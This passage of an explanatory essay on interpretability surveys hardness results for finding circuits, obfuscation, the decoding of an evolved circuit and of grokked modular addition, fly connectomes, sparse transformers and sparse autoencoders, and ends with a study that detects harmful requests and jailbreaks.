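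Adolfi and colleagues show that a fast general method for finding small circuits in a network would also solve hundreds of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. This is stronger evidence that the problem is hard than the number of candidate circuits. A network with 1,000 units has about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> sets of 20 units, but a problem with many candidates can still be easy. Route planners, for example, quickly find the shortest of an enormous number of routes.

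Researchers usually want a circuit that matches the network on every input. Even checking a proposed circuit is then hard, because the checker must rule out a mismatch on every input. The problem of finding such a circuit is complete for the class Σ<sup>p</sup><sub>2</sub>, whose typical question has the form "is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, …?" Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that match a network on test data often fail on other data.

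| Question about the network | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Are some u or fewer units enough on their own? | NP-complete | Σ<sup>p</sup><sub>2</sub>-complete |
| Could switching off u or fewer units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k or fewer units overlap with every circuit that is enough on its own? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k units from a chosen set? | as hard as NP-complete problems, but manageable if the set is small | at least as hard, but manageable if the set and the number of input units are small |
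| Which circuit is enough on its own and has a known unit it cannot lose? | fast | open |
| Which units respond to one group of inputs but not another? | fast | open |

The fourth question matters because networks sometimes compensate for a lost part, which researchers call the hydra effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this effect among the things that determine how well an intervention works.

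Probably no method for answering the first question is practical in general, even for shallow networks with small weights or when the researcher wants only a small circuit. On standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of units of the smallest possible, or as close to it in percentage terms as the researcher likes.

The fifth question is easy because the researcher can put the units in any order and imagine switching them off one by one. The whole network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so at some point the loss of a single unit breaks it. The researcher can find such a point by repeatedly testing the middle of the range and keeping a half that contains a break. This takes about ten tests for 1,000 units. The result is a working circuit and one unit it cannot lose, though the circuit may also contain hundreds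 of units that do nothing.

Another approach is to try removing each unit in turn and put it back only if the output changes. It usually gives a smaller circuit but can get stuck, as an example by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows. Suppose a search has reduced a network to three parts, which carry the digits x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>1</sub>, and the output is

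x<sub>2</sub> XOR x<sub>1</sub> XOR x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub>

The search stops because removing any one part gives wrong answers, even though the first part alone would be enough. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a well-known automated method also removes one component at a time. Because it runs fast, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to the easier problem of finding a circuit with one known breaking point.

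Programmers can translate the NP-complete problems into satisfiability, a standard logic puzzle, and existing software solves many large puzzles of this kind that come up in practice. No efficient translation exists for the first question when it covers all inputs, unless some widely held beliefs about complexity are wrong.

### Counting experiments on a brain

*An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (Ramaswamy, 2019) considers a researcher studying an animal that performs a task. The researcher has a complete wiring diagram, can silence or stimulate any set of neurons, and sees whether the animal still performs the task. Of the paper's six questions, three are about sets of neurons that are enough for the behaviour, such as the smallest such set, and three are about sets whose loss always abolishes it.

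For all six, Ramaswamy proved that a fast general method would also solve an NP-complete problem. This is true even if the researcher has an exact simulation of the nervous system, so better microscopes would not remove the barrier. Jonas and Kording had such a simulation of the 6502, but they disabled its transistors only one at a time. They did not test the about 6 million pairs or 7 billion triples, and many of the transistors that no game seemed to need may have mattered in combination.

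Ramaswamy describes the barrier as a need for exponentially many experiments, but this is a stronger claim than the assumption that P and NP differ can support. That assumption rules out methods whose running time grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons, but not methods whose running time grows faster than that but less than exponentially. The proof also covers the calculations needed to plan each experiment, so it does not limit the number of experiments if unlimited calculation is allowed between them.

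Time is also a practical barrier. Most of the animals Ramaswamy considered have more neurons than seconds in their lives, so even at one experiment per second, a researcher could not test every neuron within the animal's lifetime. But finding a working circuit with one known breaking point takes only about 40 experiments for a brain of 100 billion neurons. Researchers can also run many copies of an artificial network at once, which eases the practical problem but does not change the theorem.

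### Programs scrambled on purpose

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its design is hard to recover. This is roughly the opposite of the lock, which hid an input but left its mechanism visible.

An ideal obfuscator would scramble a program's code so that it revealed nothing people couldn't learn by running the program. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof uses two programs. The first outputs a secret value b if its input is a secret value a, and 0 otherwise. The second takes a program as input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Someone who can only send inputs to the two programs will almost certainly see only zeros, but someone who has the first program's code, however scrambled, can give it to the second and get a 1. Having the code therefore sometimes gives an advantage that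 no scrambling can remove, although the programs in the proof were designed to show this.

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It concerns pairs of programs that are the same size and give the same output for every input. An obfuscator succeeds if, for every such pair, no fast procedure can tell the scrambled version of one program from the scrambled version of the other noticeably better than by guessing.

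For example, engineers could build two circuits for adding 32-digit binary numbers, one from NAND gates and one from XOR, AND and OR gates, and pad the smaller one to the same size as the larger. If an obfuscator scrambled one of them, nobody could tell which one it was. People who tried a few sums on the scrambled circuit would soon suspect that it adds, so they could describe it at Marr's top level without knowing anything about the original algorithm. They could also trace the scrambled steps one by one, and those steps are now the real mechanism. But they could not recover the simpler design that the circuit came from.

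For years every known way to build such an obfuscator needed new assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptographers broke several of them. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction that is secure if four older problems are hard enough:

- **Learning with errors.** Multiply a secret row of numbers s by a public table A and add small errors e. The result, sA + e, where the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed number, should look random to anyone who does not know s.
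- **Learning parity with noise.** The formula is the same, but most of the errors are zero and the rest can be large. Related problems about correcting errors in codes go back to the 1950s.
- **Simple pseudo-random generators.** A function should stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, even though each output digit depends on only a few input digits.
- **The decision linear assumption.** Given g<sup>x</sup>, g<sup>y</sup>, g<sup>xr</sup> and g<sup>ys</sup> in certain algebraic groups, nobody should be able to tell g<sup>r+s</sup> from a random element. Cryptographers introduced this assumption in 2004.

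Jain, Lin and Sahai later removed the need for the first assumption. A large quantum computer would break the fourth, and the other constructions that might remain secure against one depend on newer assumptions.

If the assumptions hold, a failure to understand does not always come from a flaw in the method. The guarantee covers every fast procedure, so no practical method could recover which adder the engineers started with, even with a new concept. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) note in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that people could obfuscate AI models too.

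So far this threat is mainly theoretical. The known constructions are complicated and far too slow for ordinary use, and the cruder methods programmers use have often failed. In a 2021 contest for such methods, attackers broke all 97 entries before the contest ended.

Obfuscation does not always make a program harder to understand. Jain and colleagues explain that an obfuscator would also exist if P equalled NP, because a computer could then quickly convert all equivalent programs into one standard form. That form could be the smallest program that does the job, which would conceal the original design but might help anyone trying to understand the program.

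### Random and trained networks

Hardness theorems show that some cases cannot be solved by any fast method, but they do not show that a given network is one of those cases. Ramaswamy acknowledges this, though he finds it worrying that the hard circuits in his proof look simple. Training, unlike an obfuscator, is not designed to scramble a network. It is also very unlikely to produce a hash lock, because an input that is nearly right provides no information about which weights to change.

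Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it, citing experiments in which quick methods gave inconsistent or unfaithful circuits. This evidence is rather weak, since the failures could come from the methods rather than the networks. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, cites Ramaswamy's theorem as formal proof of some of the difficulty of understanding brains, but still thinks it reasonable to expect some description of a network that is shorter than a list of its weights and activations. Her expectation is compatible with the hardness results, because such a description need not identify the smallest circuit or answer any of Ramaswamy's six questions.

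Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, have proposed a conjecture about typical cases rather than worst cases. It concerns random reversible circuits, which turn 3n binary digits into another 3n digits and can be run backwards. In a few of these circuits, no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

If n is 5, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 inputs that end in five zeros. Each has about a 1 in 32 chance of giving an output that also ends in five zeros, so a typical circuit has about 32 such inputs. The chance that a circuit has none is roughly (31/32)<sup>1024</sup>, which is less than one in a hundred trillion.

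According to the conjecture, every circuit with this property has it for a reason that people could check. There should be a fast checker that accepts some short explanation for every circuit with the property, but rejects every explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the conjecture is true, it would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves structure for researchers to detect. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models. Even if the conjecture is true, finding an explanation could still be impractical, because the conjecture implies only that one exists and is easy to check.

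Dunbar and Aaronson wanted a version of the conjecture for neural networks, so they asked when a network with random weights behaves like a random function. For very wide networks with suitable settings, they found that outputs for different inputs become nearly independent as layers are added exactly when the units' fixed rule σ is nonlinear and averages zero:

E[σ(z)] = 0, where z follows a standard bell curve.

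The common ReLU rule, which replaces negative totals with 0, fails this condition. Two inputs that start with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of 1/π, about 0.32, after one such layer, and the correlation approaches 1 with more layers. Subtracting a constant from ReLU's output makes it meet the condition. The result describes networks before training and does not settle the conjecture, but it suggests that some common designs start out less like random functions than the hardest cases would.

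Hadad and colleagues studied small networks that classify images. They used software called a verifier to prove that each circuit's output stayed close to the whole network's for every slight change to a set of images. They compared this with a quick method that checks only sampled images.

| Image set | Average units or filters in circuit: quick / proved | Quick circuits that stayed close under all slight changes | Average time per circuit: quick / proved |
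|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds / 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds / 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds / 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits stayed close to the network, and they were only slightly larger. So on these networks most of the quick method's circuits were unreliable, although a slower method found better ones. In some other runs, Hadad and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the size of any reliable circuit and found a circuit of exactly that size. Standard software solved the NP-complete problem this involved in those cases.

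The proofs cover only slight changes to chosen images, and the networks are much smaller than a modern language model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained guarantees for language models such as GPT-2, but they had to treat each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet handle a whole model. Hadad and colleagues expect their approach to work on larger networks as verifiers improve. The hardness theorems do not rule this out, but better verifiers are unlikely ever to make the approach fast for every network.

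## Artefacts whose workings were recovered, and why

The hardness theorems are about worst cases, and researchers seldom know whether the artefact they are studying is one. They can also look at systems that once seemed opaque but were later at least partly explained. In each case, the data, the technique, the mental model or the system itself had changed.

### A circuit that nobody designed

One objection to the 6502 study was that engineers understand the chip only because engineers designed it. A circuit from the 1990s provides a test of this objection, because a search program produced it without a plan.

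Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a chip made of small cells. Software can set each cell's logic function and which neighbours it takes input from. He wanted a corner of 10 × 10 cells, controlled by 1,800 bits, to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. Thompson supplied no clock or other timing component, and many people thought the task was impossible.

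The search program started with 50 random strings of digits. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the circuit by how far its average output differed between the two pitches. Higher-scoring strings got more offspring in the next generation, with a few digits changed at random. The best circuit worked perfectly by about generation 4,100. Its diagram was a tangle of feedback loops with no visible modules.

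To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, held its output at 0 or 1, and kept the change if the circuit still worked. Some cells had so little effect that the program could not detect the loss of any one of them, though holding them all constant did noticeable harm. Thompson therefore finished the job by hand, watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time, and ended up with 32 cells whose outputs he could not hold constant if the circuit was to keep working.

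A few of the 32 cells had no wired path to the output. One of them sent its result nowhere, yet the circuit worked badly when Thompson held that result constant. The frequencies the circuit could separate also shifted when he warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the best circuit to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent.

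Two years later Thompson and Paul Layzell tried to explain the circuit. They provisionally assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, as in a designed chip. The assumption was risky because feedback loops without a clock break the rules that make logic diagrams reliable. But it gave them a diagram with three parts, from which they derived a prediction.

An AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is. When the circuit's input is high, a cascade of gates like this breaks every loop in the first two parts, and both parts should stop switching within 20 nanoseconds. The third part, which holds the output, should also stay constant. Thompson and Layzell checked this and found that the chip's power consumption fell to its resting level and that signals taken from every loop showed no activity. They also built a detector out of two cells to catch very brief pulses,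 and it caught none.

This made the circuit more puzzling. The input stays high for 500 microseconds in each cycle of the slow tone and 50 microseconds in each cycle of the fast one. The output takes the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of that high period, so something in the chip must keep a trace of how long the input was high, even though no logic was switching during that time.

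The logic diagram could not show how the circuit kept a trace of its input. A digital simulation of the circuit failed to separate the tones, and so did a copy built from separate small chips. Thompson and Layzell then went back through the evolutionary run to the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. It had the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which did not respond, so the important difference was in the physics of the chip.

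Thompson and Layzell worked out most of the rest. The length of the high half-cycle affects how the first part starts to oscillate when the input drops. The other two parts turn a difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation into a steady output, a step they reproduced in simulation. The unconnected cells lie next to the wires that carry these signals and fine-tune the delays. They did not find what keeps the trace, but they ruled out hidden circuit activity and the chip's own heat, and guessed that an unidentified capacitance slowly charges or discharges.

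They could still judge whether the circuit might misbehave after working for a long time, which matters to an engineer. They thought this very unlikely because the logic returns to the same fixed state in every cycle.

Anyone could already read the 1,800 digits. The progress came from a mental model and from experiments that showed where the model failed. Part of the circuit could therefore be understood even though nobody had designed it. However, the circuit is small, and people had designed its cells. In the part that stayed unexplained, the search had used properties of the silicon that the chip's makers meant users to ignore. A trained network running as software has no such hidden physical properties, because its arithmetic determines everything it does.

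### A network that adds by going round a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 60 + 70, which is 130, gives 17.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on this task. It had 512 neurons and an attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in the input. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to get the rest right.

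The weights looked meaningless until the researchers applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the weights that encode the two input numbers used only six, and the later parts of the network relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Waves suggest circles, and Nanda and colleagues proposed this algorithm:

1. For each frequency k, place the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, by storing the cosine and sine of that angle. Do the same for b.
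2. Combine these to get the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching rule for sines.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), and add up the scores for the five frequencies.

The wrap-around needs no extra step, because adding 113 to a number moves it round the circle a whole number of times. For 60 + 70, and with equal weight for each frequency, the score of c is

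S(c) = Σ<sub>k</sub> cos(2πk(130 − c)/113)

At c = 17 the difference is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1.

| Frequency k | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| **Total** | **5** | **−1.97** | **1.40** | **2.59** |

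Frequency 14 alone barely distinguishes 17 from 25, but the other frequencies rule 25 out. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, with 2.59 each. The real network gives the five frequencies somewhat different weights, but the principle is the same.

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by replacing or removing parts of the network. They measured error as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Giving each of the 113 possible answers equal probability would produce an error of 4.73, and the trained network's error was 0.00000024.

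- They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each built from waves of a single frequency. The error rose by 3 per cent and the network still got every answer it had got before.
- They removed the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from what the neurons pass on. The error rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.
- They removed everything except the five frequencies from the final scores. The error fell by 70 per cent.

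The last result is the most convincing, because an explanation that left out something important should have made the network worse.

The account also explained the network's grokking, its sudden late success on new pairs during training. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to watch, they could see the circular method growing between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

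Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the Clock and found that similar networks could use another one. Step 2 of the Clock requires multiplying numbers, which attention makes possible. When Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 with the attention held constant, the networks still put numbers on circles, but seemed to average the two points instead of adding their angles.

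The midpoint of two points at angles x and y lies in the direction of (x + y)/2, or exactly opposite, at a distance |cos((x − y)/2)| from the centre. Doubling the angle gives x + y either way. The score of an answer c is then

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The extra factor at the front makes the network less certain when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so a single circle can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues named the method the Pizza because the midpoints fall inside the circle, in slices that belong to different answers. When they kept only one circle in one network, the network's accuracy dropped to 33 per cent. With three circles it was 91 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

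The Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in that circle's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Both types of network gave perfect answers, but a small change in design had apparently produced a different algorithm, so an explanation of one network might not apply to the next.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that both methods are versions of one general scheme, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

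Each frequency in the network narrows down the answer only approximately. For example, frequency 14 leaves 17 and 25 nearly tied, and frequency 35 rules out 25. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied all the neurons of one frequency together, in hundreds of networks and in those that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza network. They concluded that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

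McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in the first layer take in the sum of two waves, one depending on *a* and the other on *b*, with no multiplication beforehand. If they are right, step 2 of the 2023 account needs correcting, but the circles, the key frequencies and the final sum of cosines still hold. Removing the key frequencies would ruin the network under either account, so this test could not have settled how step 2 works.

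*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the neurons combine in a simpler network without attention. After training, each neuron has one frequency and gives a noisy signal. The waves of neurons that share a frequency are shifted by evenly spread amounts, so their errors cancel, much as in a majority vote. The paper also proves why each neuron ends up with a single frequency. The frequencies compete during training, and the random starting weights determine which one dominates.

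This case supports the view that methods limited understanding. Researchers needed no new data, and the decisive idea was to use a branch of mathematics about two hundred years old. The case was also unusually favourable, because they already knew exactly what the network computed and had a well-developed theory of that task. Even so, several groups worked on this network, which does one kind of sum, for three years after the first paper had announced a full explanation.

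### The wiring of a fruit fly

Nobody designed the fruit fly's brain, so it bears on the same objection even though it is not an artefact. Biologists recently finished a wiring diagram of the adult fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The worm's wiring diagram and the perfect simulator of the 6502 both suggest that wiring alone explains little. The fly's diagram also leaves out how strongly and how quickly each neuron responds.

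Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, filled this gap by guessing what task the circuit performs. They built an artificial network with the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system. They treated the unknown properties of the neurons and connections as adjustable numbers, and trained the network to detect motion. Its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, even though they had not fitted it to recordings from real neurons.

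Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the whole central brain and did no training. They gave every neuron the same kind of simple rule. In its basic form, a neuron's voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −V + input

and the neuron fires when V reaches a threshold, after which V resets. The −V term makes the voltage leak away, so a few weak signals have no effect unless they arrive close together. The constant τ sets how fast it leaks. The wiring diagram determines which neurons receive the signal, and the chemical a neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits them.

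Shiu and colleagues then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and looked at which others fired. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that the fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would activate motor neurons, and the researchers confirmed this in living flies by activating cells with light. Switching on the model's touch-sensing neurons activated a small group of cells already known to be involved in cleaning the antennae.

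Surprisingly, such crude neurons were good enough. For these behaviours, much of the information seems to lie in which neurons connect to which, and whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory. The experiments were also better targeted than those on the 6502, because Shiu and colleagues activated a few cells whose function they knew and traced the effects.

*Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses the connections in the diagram, without simulating the brain, to work out what part of the visual scene should affect each cell. It concludes that six little-known cell types help the fly to see shapes by responding to the orientation of edges. Seung had a good idea of what to look for, because decades of research on vision had produced the concept of a cell tuned to orientation. His predictions still needed testing in living flies. He expects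 biologists to know far more about the structure of nervous systems than about their function, so many investigations will start from the wiring.

New data made all three studies possible, but each also needed an assumption from outside the data: a task, a rule for neurons, or a catalogue of things that visual cells do. Seung offers an explanation that a person can follow, whereas the two models mainly give predictions. The motion-detecting model is itself a trained network, so someone who wants to know how it detects motion still has to analyse it, though that is easier than analysing a fly.

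### Networks trained to be easier to explain

Unlike biologists, researchers who work on artificial networks can change the system they study. In November 2025, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest networks.

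The sparse networks learned to predict Python code, and Gao and colleagues gave them 20 small tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did it well when every other part of the network was frozen at its average activity. They repeated this with ordinary networks that predicted code equally well, and found that the circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller.

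The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and works like this:

1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, single or double.
2. Another has positive activity for a double mark and negative activity for a single one.
3. When the time comes to close the text, an attention component uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value.
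4. The sign of that value determines which mark the network produces.

Gao and colleagues also explained how a network selects one or two square brackets to close a list. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and produces two brackets if the average is high enough. This explanation predicts two mistakes. In a very long nested list, the average should be so diluted that the network produces too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list should raise the average and make the network produce one too many. The complete network made both mistakes, and the long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability.

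The researchers predicted errors that nobody had seen, which is a demanding test. But they had picked three tasks that looked simple, and spent about a day on each circuit. Their account of the third task, remembering what type of value a variable holds, was less complete.

A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary network of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but also makes the network worse at predicting code. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed that limit as a challenge. Gao and colleagues think that networks of this kind will probably never match the most capable models.

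The 6502 study tried several methods on one system whose workings were already known. The comparison with ordinary networks used one method on two systems with the same ability and got very different results, which suggests that part of the difficulty of understanding ordinary networks comes from how they are built and not from the task. But the method looks for circuits made of single neurons and single connections. An ordinary network could have an equally simple mechanism that uses patterns across many neurons, and this method would make it look large. Other researchers look for such patterns without altering the network, for example with sparse autoencoders.

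Later work supports the claim that sparse networks are easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether weights can be explained individually. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse networks can be, but this is not true of an ordinary network.

Cutting connections after training does not seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines image-recognition networks from which researchers had removed most of the weights. The circuits contained fewer weights only because the whole network did, and each circuit used at least as large a share of the remaining weights as before. Apparently a network has to be trained under the restriction to develop a simpler way of doing the task.

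A sparse network may work differently from the existing network that someone wants to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that makes the attention in a finished network sparse. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones only slightly more than chance would predict. The extra training had reorganised the computation, so an explanation of the new circuits is at best a rough guide to the old ones.

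Gao and colleagues tried to get round this by training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with translators between their activations at every layer. They changed the sparse network's record of which quotation mark had opened a text, and translated the change into the ordinary network. This made the ordinary network much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary but suggest that the two networks hold some of the same information in forms that researchers can match up. Gao and colleagues hope to use this method to explain narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, rather than a whole model.

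### Rebuilding the code of old games

A programmer writes a game in a readable language, with names such as "lives" and comments that explain the difficult parts. A program called a compiler then turns this source code into instructions for the processor and removes the names and comments. Companies usually sell only the result. Tools can turn the instructions back into something like source code, but with labels such as "fun42638" instead of the original names.

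Hobbyists have long tried to write new source code that compiles to exactly the same file as the original game. The work is slow and complex, and volunteer communities have built up tools and knowledge for it. Some hobbyists now use AI to help.

The technique is new and can make a great many attempts, while the games, the data and the basic concepts of programming have not changed. The task suits AI agents because software can check each attempt against the original. An agent can write a piece of code, compile it, see where the result differs from the original and try again, without a person to judge its progress.

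An exact match is very strong evidence that the code is right. It guarantees the same behaviour in every situation, including rare ones that no player has met, which no explanation of a language model can do. But it doesn't show that anybody understands the game. Suppose 100 coins earn the player an extra life. The rebuilt code might read:

`if (v3 >= 100) { v3 = v3 - 100; v7 = v7 + 1; }`

The compiler discards variable names, so code that renamed v3 and v7 to "coins" and "lives" would compile to the same file, as would code that wrongly called them "enemies" and "bombs". The check therefore can't distinguish a programmer who understands the rule from one who has misunderstood it, or from an AI agent that has merely found code that fits.

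Matching code still makes understanding easier, since people can read it, change a line and see what happens in the game. Some hobbyists work more slowly than they could with the AI because they want to understand and document the game themselves. Hobbyists also know that a readable version once existed, because people wrote it. Researchers who study a trained network can't be sure that it ever had one. They already have an exact copy of its weights, so they would learn nothing new from a perfect match, and they have no equally reliable way to check automatically whether an explanation is correct.

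## Sparse autoencoders: three explanations of a disappointing method

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) compares a neural network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the computer's memory. He argues that researchers who study the network have almost the same problem as someone rebuilding the code of an old game, who has to work out which places in memory hold the number of coins and which hold the number of lives. A weight is uninformative until someone knows what the activations on either side of it represent, just as the line y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for.

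A large network has too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Programmers have the same problem with software, and they solve it by reading the code, which is far shorter than a list of everything the program does. They can read it because memory divides into variables that they can understand one at a time. Olah therefore thinks that finding a network's variables is arguably the central task of mechanistic interpretability. He does not expect a short explanation, since the work should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program.

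### Why single neurons were the wrong variables

Single neurons were the obvious place to look for features. Each neuron applies its fixed rule to the weighted total of its own inputs, so a feature is convenient to compute with when it has a neuron to itself. Researchers have found neurons in image networks that respond to curves or to cars. But many neurons have no single role, and researchers call these polysemantic.

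Superposition would explain this as a way of saving space. For example, two neurons can hold three features with these overlapping patterns:

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect a feature, a later unit multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's pattern, adds the results and replaces a negative total with 0. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). The unit for A gets 1, while the units for B and C each get −0.5, which becomes 0. When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the units for A and B each get only about 0.5. The scheme therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret, because the first neuron's activation changes with all three features.

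A large layer can hold many more patterns with little confusion between them than a small layer can. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two patterns chosen at random typically overlap by only about 3 per cent.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping patterns, researchers need a way to find the patterns without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to do this. It takes the activations x from one place in the network and, apart from a constant, rewrites them as

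x̂ = f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>

Each d is a fixed pattern of length 1, and together these patterns make up a dictionary, often with tens of thousands of items. Each f is zero or positive and gives the strength of that item in the current text. Training adjusts the dictionary and the rule for calculating the strengths, so as to make this total as small as possible:

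‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub>)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the chosen items add up to the real activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every item used, at a rate λ that the researchers set.

The two-neuron example shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the SAE has already found A, B and C, and only A is present. Because the three patterns sum to zero, the strengths (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (5, 4, 4) all reconstruct the activations perfectly. Their penalties are λ, 4λ and 13λ, so minimising the penalty selects the description that uses A alone.

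The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate strengths. With A alone at strength f, the total is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the SAE gives a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several later designs are meant to avoid it.

Neither term measures what the items mean or what the network does with them later. Researchers who use SAEs are betting that the patterns that allow a short description of the activations are also the ones the network uses.

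### A test on harmful requests

By 2024 researchers had found many dictionary items that seemed to have one clear meaning, but nobody had a list of a language model's true features to compare them with. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods could not, and published the results in March 2025.

Smith and colleagues trained detectors to identify whether a user of the language model Gemma 2 intended harm. A harmful request may come with a jailbreak, a text designed to get round a model's refusals, and a harmless request may quote harmful text, for example to ask how many words it contains. The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, which included jailbreaks and harmless uses of harmful text that were new to the detectors.

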